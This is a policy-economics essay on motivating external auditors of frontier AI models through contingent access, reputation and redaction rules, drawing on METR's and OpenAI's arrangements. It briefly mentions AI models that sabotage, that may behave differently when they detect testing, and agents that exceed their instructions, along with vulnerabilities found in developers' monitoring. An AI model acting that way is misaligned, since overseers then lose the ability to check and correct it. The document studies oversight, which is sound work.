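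An employer whose workers shirk can raise the wage or supervise them more closely, but an access controller that already grants full access can only improve its reviews. Suppose, for illustration, that access is worth $500,000 a round and effort costs $300,000. With δ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the review must catch at least 42% of careless work to sustain full effort. If access is worth less than about $370,000, even a review that caught every careless auditor would not sustain it.

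The threat of dismissal also fails if the worker can get an equally good job the next day. This matters for auditors that, like METR, work with several developers. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the work available elsewhere is worth $200,000 a round after the cost of effort. Access must then be worth $200,000 more, or about $658,000 in the main example. Shapiro and Stiglitz note that skills specific to one job have the opposite effect, because a dismissed worker loses the value of those skills. An auditor that had built its software around one developer's systems would be in that position.

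Workers could also post a bond that they would forfeit if the employer caught them shirking. For auditors, the bond could be as large as necessary, whereas the value of access is limited. But Shapiro and Stiglitz point out that many workers could not afford a bond, and that the employer would be tempted to make false accusations and keep the money. A research nonprofit might likewise be unable to afford a $1 million bond. A neutral holder with no claim on the money would at least remove the temptation to make false accusations.

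### Making limited access go further

A review partway through the work can sometimes bring out full effort when a capped reward at the end cannot. *Midterm Review* (Cetemen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a worker whose output is a noisy measure of effort. To motivate the worker after the review, the employer must offer terms that more than make up for the remaining effort. The employer can make those terms conditional on good results at the review, so the same future benefit motivates effort both before and after it.

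The best scheme in their model has at most four outcomes. Poor results lead to dismissal without pay. Somewhat better results let the worker continue with a demanding final target, and good results lead to an easier one. Exceptional results can earn the full reward immediately, with no more work required. That last outcome makes sense when the employer has no larger reward to give, but an access controller is unlikely to want its best auditor to stop auditing.

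Cetemen and colleagues find that a very early review is worse than none because it reveals almost nothing about effort. A very late one leaves little future work to use as a reward. For a four-month audit, this suggests a review after weeks rather than days. They also prove that a review makes full effort possible only when the cap is slightly too low for a final reward alone to do so, so adding one would not be enough if access were worth a tenth of what was needed.

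Bird and Frug (2019), in *Dynamic Non-monetary Incentives*, ask how an employer should use rewards that arrive at random and disappear if the worker does not take them. Research opportunities with a new model are a fair example. When all rewards are alike, the single best method is to let the worker take every reward that arrives during a fixed period, which starts at once and is extended by each further piece of costly work. An earlier version, *Dynamic Nonmonetary Incentives* (2016), explains that the employer should not wait, because an unused opportunity is lost and a worker who has already received the rewards owed can be motivated again.

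Suppose two research opportunities a year arise at random, each worth $100,000 to an auditor that discounts the future at 10% a year (invented figures). Unlimited free access is then worth $2 million. An audit that costs $300,000 in effort earns about 19 months of free access. A second audit immediately afterwards earns about 23 more months, because the added access comes later and is therefore worth less today. After six such audits, the access controller would have promised about 23 years of access, and the remaining access would be worth too little to motivate a seventh.

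The theorem is useful for deciding how to reward auditors, but it does not establish that they will work hard. The employer in Bird and Frug's model can see whether the worker has made the costly investment. The only thing it cannot see is whether the worker had an opportunity to invest. An access controller has the harder problem of telling whether the audit was thorough. The employer also commits in advance to every future reward, which a developer might be reluctant to do if its plans change with each new AI model.

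Information about future access can be a further incentive. Liu (2021), in *Motivating Effort with Information about Future Rewards*, considers an employer that cannot pay for results but knows how much the worker would gain from finishing a task. If slow progress makes the worker increasingly pessimistic about that gain, the employer does best to reveal some of what it knows later on. For instance, it can confirm that the reward is large just when the worker is about to give up. A developer could similarly tell auditors midway through an audit how capable the next model will be. However, the worker in Liu's model has to trust the employer to follow its announced policy, and both can see when the task is complete, whereas nobody can see when an auditor has searched enough.

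### Would an access controller carry out the threat?

The repeated model assumes that an auditor that fails a review always loses its access. But if the threat of losing access works, every auditor is diligent, and those that fail were unlucky. An access controller that understood this would see little reason to exclude them, except to keep the others diligent. If auditors expect to be forgiven, however, they no longer have a reason to be diligent.

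Ablyatifov and Lukyanov (2026), in *Reputation and Delegated Public Spending*, examine a similar relationship without assuming that threats are binding. An administrator repeatedly funds an agency that may be committed to doing the work or may prefer to pocket the money. Each time, the administrator decides whether to fund the agency and whether to subject it to possible inspection, and the agency knows the decision before it acts. Future grants are the only reward. In the equilibrium they construct, the prospect of those grants can be enough to make even a dishonest agency do the work under the inspection program if, among other conditions, the future matters enough. If the agency and the administrator give next year a weight of 0.9 relative to this year, the program must inspect more than 11% of grants.

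A clean first inspection improves the agency's reputation, and the administrator then uses the program only some of the time. With the same weight of 0.9 and a program that inspects half of its grants, a dishonest agency that passes the first inspection pockets about 22% of its later grants indefinitely without failing an inspection. It does the work only when an inspection is possible. An auditor could do the same if it knew which audits the access controller would check, so checks should be unpredictable. The comparison is a little unfair to auditors, since the dishonest agency gains nothing from grants it spends properly, while an auditor benefits from access even if it works hard.

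These results also require inspections that never make false accusations. If honest and dishonest agencies both do the work but inspectors sometimes accuse them wrongly, the administrator can't tell from an accusation which kind an agency is, and so has no reason to think worse of it. When funding depends only on reputation, the agency can then pocket a grant without losing future ones, so it no longer has an incentive to do the work every time. Ablyatifov and Lukyanov leave open whether partial effort could survive. An access controller whose reviews sometimes fail diligent auditors has the same problem unless it commits to a rule in advance.

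Forgiving a failed review is even more tempting when there are few auditors to choose from. If OpenAI's four assessors were all diligent but each still failed 10% of reviews, strict exclusion would remove the first after about three rounds on average and the last after about 20. Newcomers could replace them but might find fewer flaws. In the running example, replacing an auditor that finds 60% of existing flaws with one that finds 30% would leave an extra flaw undiscovered in 6% of audits.

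A developer that dropped one of the few auditors its customers recognized would also lose some of the other benefits it wanted from auditing. Brundage and colleagues expect credible audits to reassure hesitant business and government customers, help developers win contracts and provide evidence in court. Those benefits depend on the auditor's standing.

A good supply of untested auditors makes the threat of withdrawing access more believable. Banks and Sundaram (1998), in *Optimal Retention in Agency Problems*, study an employer that cannot commit in advance and can only keep or replace workers of unknown ability. In equilibrium, the employer keeps workers whose results exceed a fixed standard. It replaces the others because bad results suggest low ability and the next worker may be better. The workers it keeps become less productive over time but remain better on average than untried ones.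 Accenture's and Anthropic's planned spending on new evaluation capacity could therefore strengthen incentives for existing auditors, even before the new auditors are as good.

Where competent auditors are scarce, a promise of deeper access is easier to believe than a threat of exclusion. The survey *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) describes the economist Jonathan Levin's limit on rewards that no court enforces. The gap between the largest and smallest reward cannot exceed δ/(1 − δ) times what the two sides gain in each period from working together, where δ is the discount factor. If δ is 0.9 and an audit produces a joint gain of $200,000 (an invented figure), the access controller can credibly vary the reward by up to nine times that gain, or $1.8 million. The limit is higher for a scarce and valuable auditor because the access controller would risk more by breaking a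 promise to it. For the same reason, a threat to end the relationship over one bad review is harder to believe.

An access controller could also promise its deepest access to whichever auditor did best that year. The controller would have no reason to be lenient, since someone would get the access anyway. But when findings are rare, the winner would often be the luckiest auditor, and with only four auditors competing, they might agree to work less hard.

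### When AI agents do the auditing

AI agents can lower the cost of effort, so that a smaller stake is enough. In the weekly search example, access had to be worth about $3.5 million to keep an auditor going for 12 weeks. If agents cut the cost of the same work from $25,000 to $5,000 a week (these figures are also invented), $700,000 would be enough. Agents might also finish the work in days instead of months, which would help auditors that get only a short time with a model.

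But c is the extra cost of diligent work, and agents help careless auditors too. Suppose they raise the diligent auditor's chance of finding an existing flaw from 60% to 70%, and the careless auditor's from 10% to 40%. D then falls from 0.1 to 0.06. If c fell only from $300,000 to $200,000, access would have to be worth $3.3 million in a single audit, up from $3 million. If c fell to $60,000, $1 million would be enough. Automation strengthens the incentive only when c falls proportionally more than D.

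The exercise at Anthropic with three saboteur models suggests that contingent access may often be enough. Both kinds of auditor would run the automated agent, and the diligent one's extra work, reading some of the agent's transcripts, took at most two hours. If most audits were like that, even modest privileges could motivate full effort. Cleverly hidden flaws would take far longer to find.

Cheaper searching also changes what counts as full effort. At $5,000 a week, an auditor that valued access at $3.5 million would do 34 weeks' worth of searching instead of 12. It would find about 93% of existing flaws, assuming optimistically that later weeks were as productive as earlier ones. The public might reasonably want still more searching, since a missed flaw in a frontier model could cost far more than another $5,000.

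Agents can also keep complete records of what they tried, and an access controller could use its own agents to check them, which would make careless work easier to catch. In the funding model, though, cheaper inspections can reduce proper spending. When inspections become cheaper, Ablyatifov and Lukyanov's administrator demands a better reputation before it relaxes, and fewer dishonest agencies do the work long enough to reach that point. If half of all agencies are honest, and the cost of the inspection program falls from 20% to 10% of a project's benefit, the share of potential funding that agencies spend properly falls from about 60% to 54%. The administrator is still better off, because it wastes less money on dishonest agencies and pays less for inspections. More accurate inspections at the same cost increase proper spending.

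Staff at an auditing organization may find their agents as hard to supervise as outsiders find the staff. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) applies a 1982 result by the economist Bengt Holmström to teams of language-model agents. When team members share what they produce but bear their own costs, there is generally no way of dividing the output that leads all of them to make the efficient effort without something more, such as monitoring or penalties. An auditor that would lose its access over a missed flaw has a reason to monitor its agents, but the staff time this takes is part of c and may become the largest part.

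## Who decides whether access continues

The fifth premise is that whoever controls access wants true findings. A developer often wants them in private, because it can fix the flaws it knows about, but a published flaw may drive away customers and invite regulation. If an auditor expects to lose access for reporting bad news, its stake in keeping access, which was meant to make it search for flaws, gives it a reason not to search. In the best-documented cases, developers have widened access after criticism, but the critics had mostly agreed with them that catastrophic risk was low.

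### The price of candor

If renewed access is worth V to the auditor and an adverse report lowers the chance of renewal by x, the auditor's expected loss from making that report is x × V. With invented figures of V = $3 million and x = 0.2, the expected loss is $600,000.

The auditor may also gain from reporting a serious flaw, through publicity, influence or new donations. If these gains, B, are worth less than $600,000, the auditor is better off with no flaw to report. It could find a flaw and hide it, but that would be dishonest and might come out later. It is easier not to look, and the auditor can then truthfully write that it found nothing.

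If B is larger, the auditor still has to cover its cost of effort. It works hard only if

**D × (B − xV) ≥ c.**

In the running example, D is 0.1 and c is $300,000, so B must be at least $3.6 million. An access controller that wanted findings could instead raise the chance of renewal by 0.2 after each one. That would change the minus sign to a plus and lower the minimum B to $2.4 million. If access were worth $6 million instead of $3 million, the two minimums would be $4.2 million and $1.8 million, so the access controller's motives matter more when the auditor values access more.

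Before the search begins, the threat adds only D × xV, or $60,000, to the $300,000 that diligence costs, because the auditor probably won't find a serious flaw. Once it has found one, the whole $600,000 is at stake. An auditor might therefore work hard in good faith and still soften its report at the end.

The developer doesn't have to threaten anyone, since the auditor acts on its own estimate of x. A developer might also reward findings that reach it privately and resent the same findings in public. It could then get full effort from its auditors while the public learned little. Under one of OpenAI's four new agreements, Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and cites a press report that OpenAI had considered buying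 Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

### METR's pilot with four developers

METR's *Frontier Risk Report* gives the fullest public account of how an auditor dealt with these pressures. The assessment ran from February 16 to March 16, 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, raw chains of thought, and nonpublic information about the models' abilities, the companies' own use and monitoring of AI, and the pace of progress. METR wrote a private report for each company, the companies approved what nonpublic information it could disclose, and METR then wrote the public report. METR says in its *Progress Report* (2026) that this access let it put a limit on the risk without the caveats its earlier projects had needed.

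No company had the right to approve the public report. This gave METR more independence than some earlier arrangements, which had required it to submit its evaluations for approval. The companies received a draft one week before the planned publication date, and METR made minor edits for accuracy and added some information in response to their comments.

A company could still leave silently at any point before it approved the release of its nonpublic information. It could therefore read its private report before deciding whether to stay. The published report names four participants, but readers cannot tell whether a fifth began and dropped out.

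An exit option like this also weakens the incentive to search. If a developer shown a serious finding would leave half the time, the auditor could publish only half of its findings. In the running example, the detection gap for published findings would fall from 0.1 to 0.05, and the reward for each published finding would have to rise from $3 million to $6 million.

The companies could also redact or anonymize any nonpublic information about themselves. METR told readers about a redaction only if it judged the information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it acknowledges that this judgment was subjective. Some interesting details that supported its main claims were removed without any note.

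METR is unusually frank that it offered the silent exit partly to protect its good relations with developers. Those relations also made it less willing to challenge redactions. METR also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety, although a customer or regulator might have found such comparisons very useful.

None of this implies that METR searched less hard, but it had to weigh the companies' goodwill even though it takes none of their money. Evidently, an independently funded auditor that needs access still risks losing it by being candid. METR says the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability. It tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026, which would again need the companies' consent.

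### What happened to auditors that criticized developers

METR's dealings with Anthropic are the best evidence that an auditor can criticize a developer without losing access. In March, METR (2026) published its review of Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage its users or developer. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but called several supporting claims weak. It disagreed most about Anthropic's alignment tests, which might have missed bad behavior if the model could tell it was being tested. METR also reviewed a revised report that Anthropic had sent in the meantime, but told readers to rely on its review of the original.

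Two weeks later, METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its staff, working inside Anthropic, found several new vulnerabilities in the company's monitoring. Anthropic kept working with METR, giving it material for a further review in May and announcing employee-like access in October.

OpenAI has behaved similarly. After METR and Redwood Research found vulnerabilities in its monitoring system, OpenAI preliminarily agreed to let METR assess its monitors again. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, published a report on GPT-5.5 independently of the developer and later tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release.

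These cases suggest that x is small for criticism that does not overturn a developer's main conclusion. A report that a model was too dangerous to release would be a much harder test. METR's finding that Anthropic had plausibly crossed its early-warning threshold came a little closer to that, but METR did not publish it until November, after Anthropic had announced the wider access.

The companies also had reasons to widen access that were largely unrelated to the quality of past audits. Anthropic says it wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. It had also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with external auditors or evaluators. News reports since late August had described a series of cases in which AI agents exceeded their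 instructions, and auditors cannot count on the same level of access once public attention moves elsewhere.

Refusals are harder to trace. METR (2026) treats even the developer's name as restricted when it works on an unreleased model, so outsiders might never know that such work had begun if it ended early. Limits on access are more visible. METR had little time with OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini in 2025, and OpenAI's November agreements provide selected materials according to "what each evaluation needs". METR's first assessment under these agreements covers a single training run, OpenAI's largest so far of its kind, though METR may choose what to investigate within it. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements, which OpenAI signed voluntarily, but agrees that they fall short of Altman's promise. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), set up by frontier developers, recommends outside assessments "where appropriate",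 which leaves developers plenty of room to decline them.

### Who controls the published evidence

Even a developer that never withdraws access can reduce what an auditor gains from a finding by removing the evidence for it. The rules on redaction have changed since the pilot.

| Arrangement | What the developer may remove | What the auditor may tell readers |
|---|---|---|
| METR's pilot, early 2026 | Any nonpublic information about itself | That a redaction occurred, if METR considers it highly relevant |
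| METR's November 2026 reports on Anthropic | Any nonpublic information | Whether Anthropic redacted anything, and whether a finding depended significantly on it |
| METR's employee-like access at Anthropic, announced in October 2026 | Information in narrow categories set in advance | What it thinks of the redactions, including whether they were justified |
| Apollo's pilot at OpenAI, from November 2026 | Confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable | How the redactions affect its conclusions |

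The employee-like access has the most generous terms for the auditor. Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, reports that Anthropic gave up any veto over publication and may redact only information such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. Anthropic also encourages its staff to talk to METR's team as they would to colleagues working on the same risks.

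Apollo has less freedom to publish what it learns in discussions with OpenAI employees. It can do so only if OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. This right is useful because repeated refusals would look bad for OpenAI.

The right to comment on redactions helps only up to a point. For its November assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, METR found some redactions hard to describe clearly without revealing what Anthropic had removed. Readers of such a report can learn that important evidence is missing, but they can't weigh that evidence or judge how hard the auditor worked. If someone other than the developer controlled access, they would therefore need to see the unredacted version.

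### Security as a reason and as an excuse

Developers have a real security reason to restrict access. In March 2026 attackers stole a key that gave METR access to public models and spent a substantial amount of METR's credits (METR, 2026). In May attackers systematically probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection it had exposed by mistake. The attempt failed, and METR believes no sensitive information leaked in either incident. It still regarded both as near misses and increased its spending on security.

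If a developer had dropped METR after two such incidents, outsiders would have struggled to tell whether it had a defensible reason or was using the incidents to get rid of a critic. METR's openness makes it slightly easier for a developer to remove a critic this way, because an auditor that publishes its near misses gives the developer grounds to exclude it.

One remedy is to agree on security requirements before the audit and have a separate security firm check whether the auditor meets them. The developer could then suspend an auditor that failed the check, whatever its audit report said, and would have to keep one that passed. The requirements wouldn't cover some urgent threats, so the developer would also need to be able to suspend access temporarily, with a quick outside review to stop the suspension from becoming permanent.

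In an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum asks companies to protect evaluators from retaliation when they use reasonable methods and reach unflattering conclusions. The letter mentions retaliatory lawsuits and loss of funding but not specifically loss of access, which would probably hurt METR more than losing a grant. Contingent access is compatible with this protection only if whoever controls access can withdraw it for poor work but never for unwelcome results. Evaluators have little protection if the developer itself decides whether the work was poor or the results were just unwelcome.

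### Four possible access controllers

A good access controller wants true findings, can recognize them and has the power to act on its decision.

| Access controller | Does it want true findings? | Can it judge them? | Can it enforce its decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Often in private, less often in public | Yes, because it knows its systems best | Yes, because it controls the logins |
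| A regulator | Usually, but politics may interfere | Only with scarce technical staff | Only with legal power over developers |
| A pool that assigns auditors at random | It has little stake in a single verdict | Only if it hires checkers | Only if developers must accept its choice |
| A panel of peers | Partly, since its members are rivals and colleagues | Yes, if they can see the work | Hardly, beyond withholding approval |

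**The developer.** Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, argues that auditors that developers choose and pay have a financial reason to be lenient, and that competition makes this worse because a developer can look for the most lenient one. Weil is writing about fees, but an auditor that wants its access renewed has a similar reason to be lenient. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should not be financially or operationally dependent on the company they evaluate. An auditor whose best research requires Anthropic's models is already somewhat dependent, and contingent access controlled by Anthropic would make it more dependent.

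The developer is well placed to assess an audit because it can often reproduce a reported flaw within hours and can tell whether its own staff had already found it. It should therefore give evidence about the audit's quality, even if someone else decides whether access continues.

**A regulator** does not lose sales when an auditor finds a flaw, but the finding is embarrassing if the regulator has already declared the model acceptable. Politicians may also press it to favor some auditors over others. Curi reports attacks on evaluators for their links to effective altruism, and an official under pressure could drop an auditor for its associations rather than its work. Published criteria and a right of appeal would make that harder.

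A regulator also needs the legal power to give auditors access to a developer's systems. Without that power, it can recommend an auditor but cannot grant or withhold access.

**A pool that assigns auditors at random** reduces the access an auditor can expect to lose by reporting candidly. Suppose an auditor's $3 million of access is spread equally over four developers. If each can refuse to have the auditor back, and an adverse report makes refusal 20 percentage points more likely, an adverse report on one of them lowers the auditor's expected access by 0.2 × $750,000 = $150,000. If developers have to accept whichever auditor the pool sends, the expected loss falls to zero. Random assignment was one of the four changes in Gujarat, for the same reason.

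A pool that did nothing else would also remove the reward for good work, because a careless auditor would be as likely to get the next assignment as a diligent one. Whoever runs the pool therefore needs experts to check the work and remove careless auditors.

Choosing auditors by lot also requires enough auditors to choose from. OpenAI's four assessors have different jobs, from Goodfire's analysis of models' internal activity to Transluce's review of alignment tests. If only one or two teams can do each job well, drawing lots among them changes little, and drawing lots across specialties would produce bad audits. Every auditor in the pool would also have to meet every developer's security requirements.

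It would still matter who runs the pool. A proposal published by Tech Policy Press would have frontier companies pay into a common AI Assessment Fund, with the Frontier Model Forum convening the founding members and providing the first money. The proposal is about funding, and pooling it would weaken the link between an auditor's income and any one client. If the same body also chose the auditors, though, the companies would collectively control access. They would have less reason to protect one another than to protect themselves, and some might welcome a rival's bad report, but they would share an interest in keeping audits cheap and undramatic.

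**A panel of peers** could decide, since other auditors are best placed to notice that a team skipped an obvious test. The AI Evaluator Forum is the nearest thing to such a panel, and SecureBio helped write its AEF-1 standard and then adopted it. But agreeing on good practice is easier than expelling a colleague. In a small field, auditors may be lenient with a rival who could be judging them next year. Two established auditors might also agree that a newcomer falls short when their real objection is that it threatens their access.

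Peers also need criteria. Practitioners interviewed for Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, who test AI products for businesses, describe a field without shared rules on independence or on what a complete evaluation includes. Shea Brown, who runs the assurance firm BABL AI, says clients can't really tell which firms can do the work. Buyers rely on personal networks and a few well-known names. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) cites Irene Solaiman of the AI company Hugging Face as saying that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Repeatable tests would also give a peer panel firmer evidence than reputation.

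The open letter suggests a low-effort form of peer review: embed several organizations and let them publish where their conclusions differ. If only one team found nothing, it would be under pressure to explain why, but teams that expected to find nothing could still agree with each other.

No single body does well on all three questions, but several bodies could divide the work. Peers could review a sample of audits, a pool could assign auditors within each specialty, and a regulator could decide who stays eligible. The developer could object to an auditor on security grounds agreed in advance. This arrangement would be slow to set up and would depend heavily on the regulator's power to make developers comply. For now, developers control access almost everywhere, and the most useful change they could make is probably to commit publicly to renewal rules before they see the findings.

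### Could a regulator do the audit itself?

Weil raises a serious objection to putting a regulator in charge. It concerns plans for a government to license private auditors, called independent verification organizations (IVOs), to check AI developers. To keep IVOs honest, the government would need a body expert enough to question their technical judgments and independent enough to resist powerful companies. Weil argues that a government with such a body would have much less reason to outsource the audits. Weil prefers mandatory insurance.

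However, checking an auditor usually takes less work than auditing a model. The PCAOB oversees the auditors of American listed companies without auditing those companies itself. To use invented figures, suppose private auditors carry out 20 audits a year at $600,000 each. After the work is done, a regulator chooses four of the audits at random and spends $100,000 inspecting the logs of each. The inspections cost $400,000 a year, compared with $12 million for the audits.

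If an inspection exposes careless work 90% of the time, a careless auditor has an 18% chance of losing its access after each audit. Under the condition for repeated audits, with δ = 0.9 and no false accusations, each round of access must be worth about 1.6 times the cost of effort in that round. If less skilled inspectors recognize careless work only half the time, the figure rises to 2.1. A regulator could therefore be noticeably worse at auditing than the firms it supervised and still get them to work carefully.

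Seeded flaws further reduce the need for expertise, but a regulator that relied on the developer to plant them would have to make sure nobody there told a favored auditor what to look for.

Independence from powerful companies does not favor either arrangement, because a regulator that did the audits itself would need it just as much.

The objection is strongest where nobody agrees on what good work looks like. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, says that researchers have yet to agree on how to test whether more capable AI systems would work against human control. Developers report results on alignment benchmarks, but outsiders struggle to tell whether training merely taught the models to do well on them. An inspector can see from the logs that an auditor never reran a suspicious test, but it is harder to judge whether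 the auditor chose the right tests. A regulator that could judge this reliably could do much of the audit itself.

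## Reputation as an incentive of its own

An auditor's results also affect its reputation for skill, and a good reputation brings donations, clients and influence regardless of who controls access to models. If reputation already made auditors work as hard as they could, the argument's sixth premise, that auditors have no other strong incentives, would be false. Reputation probably does motivate auditors, but least where the stakes are highest, because people may never find out that an auditor missed a catastrophic risk. Some clients may also prefer an auditor known to be lenient.

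### Career concerns

Economists call the wish to look capable to future employers a career concern. Eugene Fama argued in 1980 that career concerns would often make managers work hard without a special contract. Holmstrom (1999) models this idea in *Managerial Incentive Problems* and finds that it holds only under narrow conditions.

In the model, a manager's output is the sum of talent, effort and luck. Nobody, including the manager, knows how talented the manager is, and employers set next year's wage according to what this year's output suggests about that talent. The manager can look more talented by working harder. Employers expect this and allow for it, so it does not fool them, but a manager who worked less than they expected would look less talented.

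Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole (1999), in *The Economics of Career Concerns, Part I*, give the result for two periods. The manager works until the cost of a little more effort equals

**δ × T / (T + N)**,

where δ is the weight on the next period, T is the variance of talent and N is the variance of luck. Ideally the manager would go on until that cost equaled 1, the value of the extra output. If δ is 0.9 and talent and luck vary equally, the manager stops at 0.45. If luck varies nine times as much as talent, the manager stops at 0.09.

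Luck matters a lot in a search for rare flaws. Suppose the public in the running example thinks an auditor is equally likely to be skilled or unskilled. A skilled auditor that works hard finds 60% of existing flaws, while an unskilled or careless one finds 10%. A verified finding then raises the public's confidence that the auditor is skilled from 50% to 86%, and a null report lowers it to 47%. Because hard work makes a finding only ten percentage points more likely, it raises the public's confidence by less than four points on average. To justify $300,000 of effort (an invented figure), being known with certainty to be skilled would have to be worth about $7.8 million more to the auditor than being known with certainty to be unskilled.

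An established auditor has even less to gain. In Holmstrom's model, managers work less as their careers go on, because opinions of their ability settle and each new result changes them less. If the public is already 95% sure that the auditor is skilled, the $7.8 million rises to about $64 million.

The incentive lasts longer if ability keeps changing, because old results are then weaker evidence of current skill. Tests for AI models go out of date quickly, so even a well-known auditor still has reason to show that its skills are current. *Corrigendum to “Managerial Incentive Problems”* (Heinsalu, 2018) corrects some of Holmstrom's mathematics without changing the main conclusions.

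Career concerns can also make people avoid being tested. Holmstrom shows that a risk-averse manager dislikes projects that would clearly reveal whether the manager has talent, and prefers those where failure can be blamed on something else. An auditor with a good name might object to seeded flaws for this reason. It might also be happy with a short audit, because lack of time would explain a missed flaw.

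The problem is worse when people judge a decision before they know how it turned out. In *Constraining to Motivate*, Liqun Liu considers an official who can keep the status quo or choose a moderate or radical reform. Some officials prefer the status quo whatever the facts, so choosing it looks bad even when it is right. Moderate reform is safe for the official's reputation, and an official who expects to choose it has less reason to investigate. With one set of illustrative values, the official would investigate at a cost of up to 1, compared with 1.25 if no career were at stake.

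An auditor's safe choice may be a verdict of "low risk, with caveats", which annoys hardly anyone. Liu's remedy is to remove the status quo as an option, so that the moderate choice looks timid. In the same example, this can raise the cost the official is willing to bear to 1.5. But the remedy suits audits badly, because auditors would be forbidden to call a model safe, and many models may be safe.

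### Auditors with many clients

The accounting scholar Linda DeAngelo argued in 1981 that large auditors have more to lose from bad work than small ones. An auditor that already knows a client's books can audit them more cheaply than a newcomer, and switching auditors costs the client money. The auditor can therefore expect some profit from keeping each client, which tempts it to please that client. But if its misconduct is discovered, it may lose the profits from all its other clients, and a large auditor has more of them.

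Suppose, with invented figures, that each client is worth $1 million in future profit and that an honest report would lose the auditor one client. A dishonest report has a 10% chance of being exposed, in which case the auditor would lose all its other clients. Honesty is then more profitable only if the auditor has more than ten other clients. The same reasoning applies to careless work, except that the auditor gains by saving effort rather than by keeping the client's goodwill.

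There are too few frontier developers for an auditor to have ten of them as clients, but it could also work for the many companies that use AI. Apollo's plan to sell monitoring tools might give it more to lose if its reputation suffered. If it sold those tools to developers whose models it tests, though, it would also have more reason to please them.

DeAngelo's argument depends on clients leaving an auditor whose work turns out to be poor, and evidence from accounting that they do so is mixed. In an essay with Angela Pettinicchio, Mert Erinc finds that companies prefer auditors that did better in inspections by the PCAOB, the American audit regulator. Brian Daugherty of the University of Wisconsin told Compliance Week that a bad inspection report hurts the smallest firms most. They often have only one listed client, which typically moves to another small firm without a bad report. Across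 audit firms more broadly, however, weaknesses disclosed in PCAOB reports did not predict later changes in market share. Large firms may have the most business to lose, but poor work may not be very likely to make them lose it.

The collapse of Arthur Andersen, then one of the five largest accounting firms, shows that an auditor can lose its whole business. Andersen had more than 2,000 listed clients in the United States. One of them, the energy company Enron, paid it $52 million in 2000, less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue. Enron went bankrupt in December 2001 after revealing that its accounts had been badly wrong. Prosecutors indicted Andersen in March 2002 for obstructing justice by destroying Enron documents, and a jury convicted it in June. By the end of August it had stopped auditing listed companies. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but little of the firm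 remained by then.

By DeAngelo's reasoning, Andersen should never have risked so much for one client. One explanation is that all the partners shared the firm's reputation, while Enron mattered far more to the Houston partners who worked on its account. An AI auditor with a valuable reputation could have the same problem if one of its teams wanted to finish early.

It is hard to tell how much of the collapse was due to reputation. Clients had reason to leave a firm that might soon lose its right to audit them, whatever they thought of its work. Congress also tightened the rules for all the surviving firms in 2002 and created the PCAOB, so the case does not show that fear of a similar fate made them more careful. A single failure is also little evidence of how often careless audits are discovered.

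### Adding reputation to the condition

Let s be the chance that a missed flaw comes to light, and L the auditor's loss if it does. Diligence lowers the chance of missing a flaw by the detection gap D. It therefore saves the auditor D × sL on average, and the condition for full effort in a single audit becomes

**D × (V + sL) ≥ c.**

With D = 0.1 and c = $300,000, V + sL must be at least $3 million. If s is 0.1 and L is $5 million, reputation contributes $500,000, so the required access value falls from $3 million to $2.5 million. The table shows how the result depends on s. All the dollar figures are invented.

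| Chance that a miss comes to light (s) | Access value needed if L = $5 million | Loss (L) at which auditors need no other incentive |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | $0 | $5 million |
| 30% | $1.5 million | $10 million |
| 10% | $2.5 million | $30 million |
| 1% | $2.95 million | $300 million |
| 0.1% | $2.995 million | $3 billion |

An auditor cannot lose more than it has, so L is bounded, and the contribution of reputation approaches zero as s does. The $300 million in the fourth row is more than four times what METR raised in the six months to August.

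For rare catastrophic risks, s may well be near the bottom of the table. A model might be able to help someone make a biological weapon without anyone ever asking it to, and the developer might replace it within a year. If a catastrophe did happen, the public might not learn which model was involved, or whether the auditor had enough access to find the flaw.

Even in financial auditing, auditors often face no official consequences when a client's misreporting is exposed. Kedia, Khan and Rajgopal (2018) found that the SEC charged the auditor in 93 of 533 cases of misreported accounts, or 17%, and that it was less likely to charge the largest firms. Many of the other auditors may have done nothing wrong, and an auditor can lose its reputation without being charged. But the 533 cases include only misreporting that was discovered. If, for illustration, half of all misreporting stayed hidden,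 the SEC would have charged the auditor in less than 9% of cases.

A public body could raise s deliberately. It could keep old models and re-audit a random sample of them with later tools, which would be cheaper now that AI agents can do much of the searching. It could also publish auditors' results on seeded flaws, where every miss comes to light. This would also help contingent access, since a review of an auditor's access needs the same evidence.

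Dewatripont and colleagues show that better information about performance can either strengthen or weaken career concerns, so publishing every detail is not always best. In *Incentivizing Agents through Ratings*, Xiao (2026) looks for the rating scheme that produces the highest average quality when payments are impossible. For many common distributions of ability, the best scheme publishes exact scores above a minimum standard and fails everyone below it. The standard should be high if many agents are able, even though weaker ones then give up, and low enough for everyone to reach if many are weak.

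AI auditing has many newcomers, which favors a standard they can meet. But Xiao's model assumes that the rating depends on actual quality, and a rating based on null reports would not satisfy that assumption.

### Rigor for the public, leniency for clients

A reputation for rigor is worth having only if the people who choose the auditor want rigor. The public wants it, but a developer may prefer an auditor that causes little trouble. In an invented example, an auditor might lose $2 million in donations if a missed flaw came to light, but gain $3 million in work from developers that liked its approach. Its net loss, L, would then be minus $1 million, and with s = 0.1 the access value needed would rise to $3.1 million.

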